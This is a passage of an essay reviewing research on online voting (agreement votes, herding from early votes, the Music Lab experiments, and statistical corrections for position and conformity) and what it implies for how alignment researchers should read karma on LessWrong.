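When agreement voting launched, one user said he would be extremely surprised if karma didn't track agreement in most cases, and offered to bet on it. He expected the two scores to differ only in a narrow range of cases: excellent arguments for unpopular positions, banal truths, comments used as polls, and threads with a lot of social conflict.

The available data support his view. *Overall karma vs agreement karma*, an analysis of voting on the EA Forum, found a strong relationship between the two scores. Its author called this unsurprising, but a commenter replied that it had two very different explanations. People may overrate comments because they agree with them, in which case the agreement vote has failed to remove the bias it was meant to. Or people may tend to agree with true claims, which also tend to be useful, so agreement and karma would rise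 together even if every voter judged the two separately.

A third explanation is that comments with more readers get more votes of both kinds. Suppose half of all readers upvote a comment, a quarter vote that they agree with it, nobody votes against it and each vote is worth 1 point. With 20 readers it gets 10 karma and 5 agreement, and with 200 it gets 100 and 50. Across comments like these the two totals would correlate perfectly, even though no reader let one judgement influence the other. Comparing the share of voters who upvoted with the share who agreed would remove most of this effect. A strong correlation between raw totals therefore doesn't prove that voters ignore the distinction between karma and agreement, but it does mean a high agreement score on a high-karma comment adds less information than it seems to.

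### Posts, and what reactions add

LessWrong's agreement vote covers only comments, so none of this applies directly to the posts in which alignment researchers publish their work. A reader of *The perils of popularity*, a critique of the site, asked for an agreement vote on posts too, so that people could disagree with a post without also voting it off the front page. In 2026 LessWrong still didn't have one. TurnTrout's *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* lists the page elements to block to hide all votes. The list includes agreement scores for comments on both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, but only karma for posts.

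The usual reason for leaving posts out of agreement voting is that they make too many claims. An EA Forum developer gave this reason in the discussion of *Feedback requested EA Forum reactions*, and a user replied that people do disagree with whole posts and downvote them because there is no other button. One critical post on that forum stood at −5 after 17 votes, and a reader's charitable explanation was that people who found it important but wrong had no way to say so. The EA Forum changed its policy in October 2023, when *Forum update* (Hasselblad and Etherington, 2023) announced reactions on posts, including anonymous agreement and disagreement.

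LessWrong users had considered letting authors name one claim for readers to vote on, but that claim may be much weaker than the post. Shortly before the launch, Yudkowsky had published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. If he had asked readers whether the risk of extinction was at least 50%, many would have agreed, and at first glance they would have seemed to endorse the whole list.

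A researcher who posts on LessWrong therefore gets a single score that mixes disagreement with dislike. If her post has 150 karma, some readers may have upvoted it while thinking its conclusion false, and the score doesn't show how many. She can learn more from the comments. If someone writes that her two monitors probably miss the same lies, the agreement score on that comment shows how many of the people who read the objection accept it. She can also post each of her main claims, such as "The monitors fail independently", as a separate comment for people to vote on, as one user tried in the launch thread. However, only readers who reach the comments will vote on these claims, and they may differ from those who voted on the post.

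Reactions are more specific than votes. Ruby (2023), in *You now can enable reacts on your own posts!*, invited LessWrong authors to turn on a set of labelled icons in the threads under their posts, and the team soon made them the default. Unlike votes, reactions show who used them, and the site's guide, *LessWrong reacts*, gives this as the reason for having an "Agreed" icon alongside the agreement vote. Other icons mark an argument as strong or weak, or mark a point as a "crux", meaning that the reader's other beliefs would change if they changed their mind about it. Readers can also attach an icon to a particular phrase in a comment, and by 2023 the choices included "locally invalid", for a step that doesn't follow.

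For an author looking for mistakes, a specialist's "locally invalid" reaction to the line 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 is more useful than anonymous disagreement votes on the whole comment, because it shows her where the problem is and whom to ask about it. But an EA Forum user warned that people who fear for their careers may not react honestly if everyone can see who they are. A junior researcher, for example, could well hesitate to mark a possible employer's argument as weak. A reaction also takes as little effort as a vote, and careless reactions are as visible as careful ones.

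### When voters share a mistake

Agreement is evidence of correctness only if readers are more likely to agree with a claim when it is true. How strong that evidence is depends on whether readers' errors are independent. Suppose eleven readers each have a 70% chance of judging a claim correctly. If they judge it separately, a majority will be right about 92% of the time. If they all take their opinion from the same popular post, they will be right or wrong together, and the majority will be right only 70% of the time, even though the agreement score would look just as strong.

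A common misconception can do more damage than that. Multiplying the two miss rates looks like school probability, so each reader might have only a 30% chance of seeing that it is wrong here. Even if the eleven readers vote independently, the majority will then be right only about 8% of the time, and a larger crowd would do worse. A comment defending the calculation could reach +30 agreement, while a comment pointing out that both monitors learned from the same data falls to −12.

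Those scores would accurately measure what the author's readers believe about the monitors. To find out whether the monitors fail independently, she would have to run them on the same set of known lies and count how many got past both.

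## Do early votes change later ones?

On LessWrong, most readers see the score from earlier readers' votes before they judge a post. If the two-monitor post gets three quick upvotes, the next reader may check its multiplication less carefully, and a few people's first impressions could account for much of the final score.

### Why comparing scores isn't enough

In February 2012, a LessWrong user called Grognor noticed that the first comment on many of the site's top-scoring articles began by announcing an upvote. An article he greatly admired had only 23 points, and its first comment began "not upvoted". He suspected that these comments were swaying voters. Another user, Boxo, suggested that a post's appeal might explain both the score and the comment, since some posts make people want to upvote them and a few of those people also write a comment about it. Gwern reproduces the exchange in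 *LW anchoring experiment*, and it led him to run an experiment.

Posts with five upvotes in their first hour surely end up with more karma than posts with none, but the quality of the posts could explain both the early votes and the later ones. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes a survey in which Reddit users said that other people's votes had little effect on their own. Experiments on Reddit and a similar site suggest otherwise. The experiments gave an extra early vote to items chosen at random, so quality can't explain a consistent difference in later votes.

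### A random vote on 101,281 comments

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran the best-known of these experiments (*Social Influence Bias*, 2013) on an unnamed news-aggregation site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote, then tracked how other users voted on them.

The next person to see a comment was 32% more likely to upvote it if it had received the random upvote. This is a relative increase, so if 50 in 1,000 viewers would normally have upvoted, 66 would with the random upvote. People didn't downvote these comments more than usual, so the advantage accumulated, and the comments' final ratings were 25% higher on average. According to MIT News, the comments were also 30% more likely to reach a very high rating.

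Random downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted further downvotes, but also extra upvotes from people who apparently thought the comment had been treated unfairly. Taylor explained in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the two reactions cancelled out. Aral thought people were more sceptical of negative opinions than of positive ones. Duncan Watts, who studies social influence at Microsoft Research, said the difference would be easier to explain if the site's users were generally inclined to be positive, and asked whether other sites would show the same pattern.

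Herding also depended on whether people saw the opinions of friends or enemies. Watts said it was friends who counteracted the false downvotes. An unknown researcher posting on LessWrong for the first time may have no friends there to do this.

The researchers found positive herding on politics, business, and culture and society, but could not detect any on economics, IT, general news or "fun". The result for IT might reassure alignment researchers a little, but each topic had only some of the comments, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Matthew Jackson, an economist at Stanford, wondered whether herding was stronger on subjective or emotional subjects. If so, a post on AI strategy might be more vulnerable to herding than a proof, but the experiment didn't test this.

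### Changed opinions or more voters?

An early upvote can raise a score without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose 50 people would normally vote on a comment, 40 up and 10 down, for a score of 30. If the early upvote draws attention to the comment and 60 people vote in the same proportions, the score is 36 (48 up, 12 down). The score is also 36 if 50 people vote but three switch from down to up (43 up, 7 down).

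An early vote can affect a comment's later score by changing who votes or by changing how people judge the comment. To separate the two, the researchers repeatedly observed whether the same users voted up, voted down or did not vote. Random upvotes and downvotes both increased turnout, which alone would raise scores on a site where most votes are upvotes. Taylor reported little evidence that an early upvote mainly brought out people who upvote everything, but the share of upvotes changed within groups of similar users. He concluded that changed opinions were at least one significant part of the effect. He also said that the reviewers at *Science* had pressed the researchers on this point.

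### The Reddit experiments

Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015), in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program picked the newest post every two minutes and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, with equal probability. The vote came after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later the program recorded the post's score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. They collected 93,019 posts.

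An extra upvote raised the final score by 11.02% on average, and an extra downvote lowered it by 5.15%. Most posts ended with 2 points or fewer with or without an extra vote. The upvote left the median score at 2, while the downvote reduced it to 1. The upvote had a larger effect near the top, making posts 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000 points, though that estimate depends on the small number of posts that get that far. The downvote didn't reduce a post's chance of reaching the very top.

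Glenski and Weninger reported different results from a parallel experiment on 96,486 comments. An extra upvote didn't significantly raise the average score, although comparing the full range of scores showed a slight upward shift. An extra downvote cut the average by 37.4%.

| Experiment | Sample | Extra upvote | Extra downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues | 101,281 comments | 25% higher | no lasting change |
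| Glenski and colleagues | 93,019 Reddit posts | 11.02% higher | 5.15% lower |
| Glenski and Weninger | 96,486 Reddit comments | no significant change | 37.4% lower |

The sites' rules for ordering content may explain much of the disagreement. The site in the 2013 experiment didn't sort comments by popularity, so an extra upvote changed the score people saw but not how easily they found the comment. On Reddit, an upvote also moves a post up the page. Glenski and Weninger attributed most of the rise in post scores to this greater visibility. A post that more people see can get more votes even if nobody pays attention to its score.

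For comments, the researchers suspected that Reddit's display limit was responsible. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, so in a long thread one early downvote could hide a new comment before anyone could offset the vote. This explanation is plausible, but they couldn't test it because they hadn't recorded where each comment appeared.

The comment experiment also has a problem with its group sizes. If each treatment was equally likely, each group should have contained about 32,160 comments, give or take a few hundred, but 35,704 comments got an upvote, 31,830 got a downvote and 28,952 got neither. Chance doesn't produce gaps that large. Either the program didn't assign the treatments evenly, or more comments went missing from some groups than from others. If the missing comments were unusual, the comparison is biased. (The paper's introduction gives the sample as 128,316, which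 is the total with the downvoted group counted twice.) The groups in the post experiment are close to equal, so its results are more trustworthy.

Timing mattered less than the researchers expected. For posts, a vote cast an hour after publication had nearly as much effect as an immediate one. For comments, an upvote had less effect the later it was cast, and no clear effect after an hour's delay.

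Together, the experiments give good evidence that one arbitrary upvote can raise a final score, and much weaker evidence about downvotes. The idea that crowds correct unfair downvotes but not unfair upvotes comes from one site, and neither Reddit experiment reproduced it.

### Gwern's coin flips on LessWrong

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and LessWrong regular, tested Grognor's suspicion on LessWrong. He registered a second account, Rhwawn, and used it for some genuine comments and votes so that it would look like an ordinary user's. Whenever he published a post, he flipped a coin to decide what to comment from Rhwawn. He wrote "Upvoted" with a stock reason such as "very interesting" if it landed heads, and "Downvoted" with a reason such as "not enough math" if it landed tails. He recorded the post's karma about a month later. To get more data, he recruited other frequent authors to do the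 same with their posts.

In the experiment, the eight posts with a favourable first comment averaged 44 karma, and the nine with an unfavourable one averaged about 21. One post by Scott Alexander, who wrote on LessWrong as Yvain, had 120 karma and accounted for much of the gap. Without it, the favourable group's average falls to 33 and its median is 22, compared with a median of 19 for the unfavourable group.

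Gwern compared the groups with a rank test, which uses only the order of the scores, so one enormous value has little effect on the result. The test gave p = 0.11, meaning that if the comments had no effect, coin flips alone would produce a difference in ranks at least this large about 11% of the time. Without the popular post, p rose to 0.20. One of his other analyses gave extremely small p-values, but it used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of the scores roughly equals their average. In the unfavourable group the variance was about 137 and the average 21, so the model greatly understates how much karma varies by chance.

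A sample this small had little chance of detecting an effect of realistic size. If the true effect were 25%, as on the 2013 site, and posts varied as much as Gwern's did without the most popular one, a standard rule of thumb suggests that an experiment would need roughly 150 posts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Even without his most popular post, Gwern's gap is about 60%, far larger than the big experiments found. Gaps in small samples are often much larger than the true effect, so this one is a poor estimate of how much a first comment matters.

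The experiment had weaknesses too. Gwern had planned to run it for a year but stopped in September 2012 because he had lost interest and it was putting him off posting. When Gwern published the results on LessWrong in January 2013, Kaj Sotala admitted that he had soon forgotten to add the comments to his own posts, and Gwern replied that others had lapsed as well. This would bias the result if authors were more likely to forget after a coin flip that called for criticism of their own work.

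Another user, Vladimir Nesov, objected that the stock reasons were so nonsensical that readers may have seen the comments as "insane" instead of positive or negative. But readers did treat the two kinds differently, as the unfavourable comments ended with about −6 karma on average and the favourable ones with about 0. Nesov said that LessWrong users tended to vote silly praise back up to zero, which he considered a dangerous weakness. Some of the unfavourable comments may have sunk too far for later readers to notice, and others may have made readers sympathise with the author.

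Most importantly, Rhwawn never voted on the posts in the experiment. *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, describes the account as also upvoting or downvoting each post, but Gwern's own write-up rules this out. Gwern's experiment tested whether a stranger's announcement sways voters, not whether a visible score does. The result is a reason to run a larger experiment, but it can't by itself establish that herding happens on LessWrong.

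### Do experts follow one another?

Alignment researchers might be harder to sway than people commenting on the news, because they know more about the subject and some of them enjoy disagreeing. Experiments on scientific reviewers have had mixed results.

In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues asked medical-school faculty to score research proposals, showed 247 of them invented scores attributed to anonymous "other reviewers", and let them revise. They changed their scores 47% of the time. Reviewers who had given a very good score lowered it in 64% of cases after seeing worse ones, but those who had given a very bad score raised it in only 24% of cases after seeing better ones. This is the opposite of the pattern on the 2013 news site, where negative votes had less lasting influence than positive ones.

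*When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, which covers two grant competitions and 369 evaluators, found the same pull towards low scores. The reasons evaluators gave for changing their scores suggest that seeing a critical score made them look harder for weaknesses. This kind of influence makes later votes depend on earlier ones, but it can also make the final score a better guide to correctness. For example, an early downvote on the two-monitor post might prompt a specialist to check the multiplication and find a real error.

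Experts sometimes resist influence altogether. In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) studied 1,544 papers submitted to the International Conference on Machine Learning whose outcome looked uncertain. They asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion for about half the papers, chosen at random, and the least favourable reviewer to open it for the rest. Enough reviewers complied that the opening reviewers' initial scores averaged 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second, on a scale from 1 to 6.

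The conference accepted 21% of papers whose discussion began with a favourable reviewer and 25% of those whose discussion began with an unfavourable one, a difference small enough to be chance (p = 0.12). If reviewers followed whoever spoke first, the first group should have done better. Reviewers' scores did move closer together during the discussion, but by the same amount in both groups.

These conference reviewers had all read the paper and submitted a score before the discussion began. The medical reviewers had also scored independently first, so doing that can't fully protect reviewers from influence. But the medical reviewers saw only numbers, while the conference reviewers exchanged arguments, and the conference experimenters varied only who spoke first. LessWrong voters usually see only a number, and they see it before forming a view.

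### What carries over to LessWrong

The large experiments all took place on other sites, and several differences suggest that early votes could matter more on LessWrong. The experimenters cast votes worth 1 point, whereas one strong upvote on LessWrong can add 9 or more and look like the approval of several people. Most LessWrong posts also get far fewer votes than a successful post on Reddit, so there are fewer later votes to offset a chance early one. LessWrong also uses karma to decide what people see, as Reddit does but the site in the 2013 experiment did not. *Meta*, a LessWrong post about that experiment, pointed out this difference and predicted that it would make the bias worse.

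Other habits work against herding. Some LessWrong users vote to move a post towards the score they think it deserves, and a developer strongly upvotes work that he thinks received an unfair early downvote. In the discussion of Turner's post, one user said that a high score made him more eager to look for a serious flaw, since finding one would earn more status. Another puts more effort into criticising popular posts because they mislead more people. These readers' comments may correct an inflated score by persuading others to vote differently.

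Herding probably happens on LessWrong, but nobody knows how much. If an early upvote raised a post's final karma by 25%, as in the 2013 experiment, a post with 150 karma would still have had 120 without it. An effect of this size wouldn't explain why readers gave the two-monitor post 150 karma instead of 20, so an author shouldn't attribute a large difference to one early vote. But 25% is an average for 1-point votes, and a few posts may gain or lose far more. The risk is greatest near zero karma, where one strong downvote can hide an unknown author's post before anyone has a chance to disagree.

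LessWrong's developers could measure the effect with an experiment, but they seem unlikely to try. When a user suggested testing Turner's proposals on a random half of readers, Oliver Habryka replied that he had spent hundreds of hours on such tests and had "basically never learned anything useful from them". Another commenter proposed adding random noise to the displayed scores and checking whether each person's votes followed it. The commenter wanted to give conformists an embarrassing "sheep score", but the same data would also show how much herding occurs across the site.

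### Hiding the score

Readers who want to judge for themselves can hide the votes. The first LessWrong had an optional "anti-kibitzer" mode that hid authors' names and karma. The rebuilt site launched without it, and users wrote browser scripts to replace it. *Modesty and diversity* recommended reading and voting with names and scores hidden, then revealing them to form an overall view. A commenter on *LessWrong v2.0 Anti-Kibitzer (hides comment authors and vote counts)* noted that GreaterWrong has the mode built in. LessWrong's settings now let readers hide usernames, but Turner needed a browser filter to remove the scores.

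The evidence on whether people use tools that hide vote counts is anecdotal. One EA Forum user said they had hidden the counts for a couple of months with a browser plugin and thought the site should probably do it by default. A LessWrong user who hid the scores after joining lost much of his motivation to read anything and turned them back on about a week later. He suspected this was a bad sign about how he read the site.

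Turner wanted LessWrong to hide a comment's karma and agreement scores for its first hour, when chance affects them most, and then show them below the text. Habryka objected that readers need scores to decide what to read. He reads perhaps a tenth of what he scrolls past, and is much more likely to stop for a comment with 35 points than for one with 2. He also worried that hiding scores would keep him from noticing and rescuing good work that gets an early downvote. By the end of the exchange he was half persuaded to hide early scores on comments under posts, but not on posts themselves, where losing visibility early does more damage.

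As a compromise, another user suggested that people could either see the scores or vote, but not both, or that votes cast without seeing the score could count for more. Readers could still use scores to decide what to read, while people who had judged independently would have more influence. This would also reduce the number of votes, since many people would presumably choose to see the scores.

An alignment researcher can use GreaterWrong's hidden mode to keep existing scores from influencing her votes, but readers who leave scores visible may still be influenced when they vote on her posts. Even if every reader hid the scores, LessWrong would still use karma to order its front page, so early votes would affect how many people saw her work.

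## If voters influence one another, does popularity still reflect quality?

On LessWrong, upvotes raise a post's position on the front page, a higher position brings more readers, and some of those readers vote. This loop can turn a small chance difference in the first hour's votes into a large difference in karma, even if every reader votes honestly and ignores the score.

Suppose posts A and B go up at the same time, one in ten readers would upvote each, and every vote is worth 1 point. In the first hour, 20 people see each post. Each should get about 2 points, but by chance A gets 3 and B gets 1. A then sits higher on the page, so 60 people an hour see it while 20 see B. A gains about 6 points an hour and B about 2. Ten hours later, A has about 63 points and B has about 21.

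B would need upvotes from three readers in ten, instead of one, to gain points as fast as A. The front page also demotes posts as they age, which eventually slows A down, but by then most of B's potential readers have moved on. Dividing points by readers would put the two posts level again, because A has 63 points from 620 readers and B has 21 from 220, so about 10% of readers upvoted each.

The feedback loop between votes and visibility is easy to see on Hacker News, whose ranking formula LessWrong borrowed. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) compared articles that entered the site's main ranking with exactly 3 upvotes, within half an hour of submission. Their starting page depended on the scores and ages of the other articles at that moment. Those that started on the first page ended with a median of 35 upvotes, against 5 for the second page and 4 for the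 third. Few people look at the second page, so articles that start there have little chance to gain votes.

### Eight copies of the same music market

An author who wants to know how much of her karma was luck would need to publish the same post in several copies of LessWrong. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a similar experiment with pop music. The 14,341 visitors to a website called Music Lab, mostly from a site popular with teenagers, could play 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them from one to five stars and download any they liked.

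A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The software randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight groups, where they could also see how many earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. Each group's counts started at zero and were hidden from the other groups. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each of the eight groups each time. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second, visitors who could see download counts saw the songs in a single column, ordered from most to least downloaded.

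The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among visitors who saw no download counts. Visible counts made success both more unequal and harder to predict. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reports the inequality as a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs get equal shares and approaches 1 if one song gets everything. The coefficient was 0.25 without counts and 0.35 with them in the first run, and 0.20 without and 0.51 with them in the second.

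The differences between groups matter more for an author. In the second run, each group made about 1,000 downloads, or 21 per song, and a song's total differed between two groups by about 13 on average. When the researchers randomly split the visitors who saw no counts into two halves, the average difference was about 4. In the first run, where downloads didn't affect position, the average difference was about 7 between groups and 4 between the random halves. A change of audience may explain some of the extra unpredictability in the second run, since Salganik and colleagues recruited from different parts of the teenage site and the share of women rose from 36% to 74%. But within each run, visitors were randomly assigned to see the counts or not.

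Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality varied most in rank. The best songs varied most in their share of downloads, because a change of a few places near the top made a large difference to that share. If karma behaves like this, a very high score is decent evidence that readers would have liked the post without influence from other voters, but two posts in the middle could easily have swapped places.

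Krumme and colleagues also separated a visitor's choice of which song to play from the later decision to download it. Download counts and screen position affected which songs people played. Once people had played a song, they were no more likely to download it because others had. Half of the visitors played no more than one song, so what they noticed first mattered a great deal.

Karma could work the same way, with a high score bringing a post more readers who then judge it for themselves. But a Music Lab visitor had to play and rate a song before downloading it, whereas a LessWrong reader can upvote a post after reading one paragraph. The random-vote experiments also found signs that early votes change opinions as well as attention.

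Krumme and colleagues tested whether luck matters less as more people vote, using a simulation that reproduced the Music Lab results and extended them from about 2,500 plays per group to 100,000. The differences between groups shrank by about 99% when counts were hidden, but by only about a third when they were visible, because early luck kept steering later visitors. The extra plays did help the better songs, and downloads rose from 39 to 51 per 100 plays. A score based on 300 votes therefore isn't necessarily much more reliable than one based on 30, if the first few votes decided how many people would see the post.

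### When a false lead lasts

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested the feedback loop more severely by showing people false download counts. In a music market with 12,207 participants, they reversed the true popularity ranking, so that the least popular song appeared with the most popular song's download count. They then let new downloads add to the false counts.

For most songs, the false popularity became partly real over time. But the very best songs eventually recovered, so the reversed order didn't hold for the market as a whole. Participants also downloaded fewer songs, presumably because the display led them to songs they didn't like. An excellent post might therefore survive a bad start if people keep coming across it, but most research posts are good at best and probably wouldn't.

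Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether crowds correct a false lead. *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for choices between two options. Suppose that 45% of people would choose A and 55% would choose B if the two were equally popular, a difference in appeal of 10 percentage points. Suppose also that people care which option is ahead, so A's chance of being chosen jumps by 20 points, from 35% when it is just behind to 55% when it is just ahead. Because the jump is larger than the difference in appeal, more than half of newcomers choose A once it has a narrow lead, and the lead can last even though more people would have preferred B. If the jump were only 6 points, A would attract 48% of newcomers when just ahead, and its lead would disappear.

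In general, the less appealing option can stay ahead permanently whenever M is larger than d. With M = 0.20 and d = 0.10, the calculated chance of this is at least 13%. Gelastopoulos and colleagues checked the rule against three earlier experiments. The less appealing option finished ahead in at least one group for 28 of the 29 questions where M exceeded d, but for only 5 of the 26 where M was smaller. In one of the experiments, the researchers gave the less appealing option a false lead of about 110 votes to 10, and the crowd reversed it on all seven questions, which were mainly about taste.

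The jump was largest on geometry questions, which needed specific expertise, and small on most questions of taste. This should worry alignment researchers a little, since a reader who can't follow a proof has more reason to rely on other people's votes than someone judging a painting. The rule doesn't apply directly to LessWrong, where readers can upvote two competing posts. Still, sorting by karma creates similar jumps, because one extra point can move a post above its neighbour and change how many people see each.

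### Popularity on Reddit and Hacker News

Stoddard expected real sites to show the same pattern as Music Lab's artificial market. He defined an article's quality as the score it would get if the site showed every article to the same number of randomly chosen users, with scores and comment counts hidden. Nobody could run that experiment on Reddit or Hacker News, so he tried to estimate the result from ordinary voting. For about two weeks in 2014, he recorded each article's position and votes every ten minutes.

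He then fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts of events:

expected votes in ten minutes = exp(position + quality + a × age + b × log(current score))

The position term reflects how many people look at that place on the page, and the quality term is specific to the article. The number a accounts for articles going stale, and b accounts for people reacting to the score. The terms are added inside an exponential, so their effects multiply. If third place brings one article twice as many votes as twentieth place would, it does the same for every article.

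The model can separate quality from position because articles move between positions. Suppose, ignoring age and score, that one article gets 8 votes in ten minutes in third place and 4 in ten minutes in twentieth. Third place then brings twice as many votes as twentieth. If another article gets 4 votes in ten minutes in third place, it has half the quality of the first, even though the two would gain votes at the same rate when the first was in twentieth place and the second in third.

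Stoddard tested the method on data from Music Lab, where the answer was known. He used the downloads of people who could see download counts to predict the downloads of people who couldn't. His predictions were too low overall, but the proportions between songs were very close to correct.

On the real sites, Stoddard compared estimated quality with the final score using Spearman's correlation, which is calculated on ranks instead of raw numbers. The correlation was 0.80 on Hacker News. On five Reddit communities, it ranged from 0.54 for world news to 0.75 for "today I learned", a collection of surprising facts. Few mediocre articles became hits, and few good ones ended with low scores. Stoddard concluded that popularity reflected quality more strongly than he had expected.

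Stoddard's result is encouraging, but less so than it first appears. By the same calculation, popularity tracked quality about as well in Reddit's two news communities (0.54 and 0.59) as in Music Lab (0.57), the market that had made popularity look unreliable. Stoddard also estimated quality from the same votes that made up the score, so an article that happened to attract a few extra voters would rise on both measures, making the correlation too high.

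The largest gap in Stoddard's study is the articles he had to leave out. People submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News during the study, but only 1,500 reached the main ranking, and the others had too few votes to analyse. Stoddard cites earlier research which found that over half of the popular images on Reddit had appeared there before without success. His own data also show that only 59% of popular Reddit videos with more than a million YouTube views had succeeded at their first submission.

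Popularity is therefore a fair guide to appeal for posts that got a reasonable amount of attention, but a poor one for posts that few people saw. That limitation matters more to an unknown researcher. If her post stops at 6 karma, these results give her little reason to think a larger audience would have disliked it. Reposting rescues some ignored material on Reddit, but repeatedly posting the same essay on LessWrong would probably annoy people.

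### Correcting votes for position and herding

Stoddard's regression mainly corrects for exposure. Other models are designed to weigh each vote by the circumstances in which someone cast it. In *Beyond Exchangeability*, Lee, Jin and Mimno (2016) call their model the Chinese Voting Process, after the "Chinese restaurant process", a mathematical model in which newcomers tend to join the tables that already have the most people. They applied it to reviews of 363 products on Amazon and to answers on 82 forums on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

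The model splits voting into two steps. A user first picks an answer to vote on, and is more likely to pick one near the top. The user then votes up or down, and the probability of an upvote depends on the answer's hidden quality, its length relative to the other answers, and the balance of its earlier votes. The researchers estimate the hidden quality by fitting the model to the full sequence of votes.

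The order of the votes affects how the model rates an answer. Suppose two answers both end at zero, one after three upvotes followed by three downvotes, the other after alternating upvotes and downvotes. In the first case, the fourth voter went against a clear majority, which the model treats as stronger evidence than a vote that follows the crowd. It therefore rates the first answer slightly lower, at −0.175 compared with −0.166 for the second.

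Lee and colleagues had no record of which answers were good, so they used the tone of the comments under each answer, as scored by software, as a proxy for quality. On average across the communities, ranking answers by the model's estimate of quality fitted the tone of the comments with less than half the error of the site's own ranking (0.012 against 0.028). This suggests that the model removes some noise, but it doesn't establish that the top answers were right, since people can write warm comments under a wrong answer.

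Liu, Wang and Lee (2025) built on this work in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*. They objected that the earlier model ignores an answer's position when it predicts whether a vote will be up or down. Their model includes position along with earlier votes and length. It estimates how people would have voted on the same text in other positions and with other vote histories, then averages the results. If two answers each got three upvotes, but one was always at the top and the other always second, the one in second place gets the higher estimate (0.486 against 0.466) because its votes were harder to win.

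The researchers tested the method on the 120 largest StackExchange communities, with data up to October 2022. They used two stand-ins for true quality: the tone of the comments, and a helpfulness score from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024. For each question they compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of answers in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders, and around 0 if they are unrelated. These are the average values against GPT-4o's scores in five of the communities:

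| Community | Plain vote totals | Chinese Voting Process | Counterfactual Voting Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Ask Ubuntu | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| MathOverflow | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Theoretical computer science | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Philosophy | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

By this measure, the new method did best of the three in 75% of the communities, and by the tone of comments it did best in 74%. So it usually helps, but the correlations are all low. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.26 means that the two rankings agree on 63% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. For MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians, the correction raises agreement from about 55% to 57%. Either votes on these sites are a weak measure of quality even after correction, or the stand-ins for quality are.

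There are good reasons to doubt the stand-ins. Liu and colleagues regard comments as more independent than votes because they take more effort to write, but commenters can usually see an answer's score too. The two stand-ins also overlap, because the prompt gave GPT-4o up to four comments along with each answer and asked it to take them into account. In the sample prompt, someone asks for a book on Lie groups, a topic in mathematics, and the commenters mostly suggest other books and lecture notes. Readers can tell very little from the tone of such comments about whether the answer was good.

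In a separate test on simulated votes, where the true qualities were known, the new method reached a tau of 0.49 for politics, against 0.48 for the older model and 0.38 for plain vote totals. But the researchers generated those votes from their own model, so the test can't show whether real voters behave as the model assumes. The model assumes that the only influences on voters besides quality are earlier votes, position and the length of the answer, which looks especially doubtful for a research forum. If a famous author's work starts higher on the page and readers also treat it more kindly, the model's estimate of quality will include part of the effect of fame.

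The models also estimate how strongly each community follows the majority, and Liu and colleagues report high conformity on MathOverflow. The measure compares the chance that a voter agrees with earlier voters to the chance that the voter disagrees, so it can be high because experts herd or because answers are plainly right or wrong. The researchers connect the result with the exact, provable nature of mathematics.

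Applying any of these methods to LessWrong would require a record of when each vote arrived and where the post stood at the time. Stoddard could rely on nearly everyone seeing the same list, but LessWrong's default front page now mixes in recommendations chosen for each user, so a post has no single position to correct for. The model would also need a rule for strong votes, since a vote worth 9 points comes from one person's judgement and shouldn't count as nine pieces of evidence.

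### What "quality" means in these studies

Salganik and colleagues measured quality by what people downloaded when they couldn't see download counts, and Stoddard measured it by the votes an article would get under equal exposure. Both methods capture appeal with the distortions removed, which is about the best measure of quality a pop song allows. GPT-4o's helpfulness scores come closer to assessing content, but a helpful answer isn't necessarily correct, and the comments influenced those scores.

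People can like a research claim that is false. Suppose LessWrong showed the two-monitor post to 1,000 readers with the score hidden, and did the same with a duller post that handles the shared failures correctly. If 150 people upvote the first and 50 upvote the second, the experiment has measured quality perfectly by Stoddard's definition, and the two-monitor post has three times as much of it despite its faulty multiplication. On the real site, luck with exposure might have given the correct post 90 karma and the two-monitor post 60. Correcting perfectly for that luck would rank the faulty post above the correct one.

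The same problem arises even where researchers know the true answer. One of the experiments that Gelastopoulos and colleagues reanalysed used 30 factual questions. For consistency with the other experiments, they labelled whichever answer fewer people chose on their own as "less appealing", even if it was correct. On some of those questions, a crowd that "corrects itself" could therefore be returning to the wrong answer that more people chose on their own.

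Correcting for herding can sometimes make a score more accurate. Suppose the two-monitor post collects thirty upvotes before someone comments that both monitors were trained on the same data, and the next ten voters downvote it. The Chinese Voting Process would give those ten votes extra weight because they went against a large majority, which improves the score here because the later voters knew about the error. But it would give the same weight to ten downvotes on a sound post from readers who had believed a mistaken rebuttal.

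## Does karma predict how posts are judged later?

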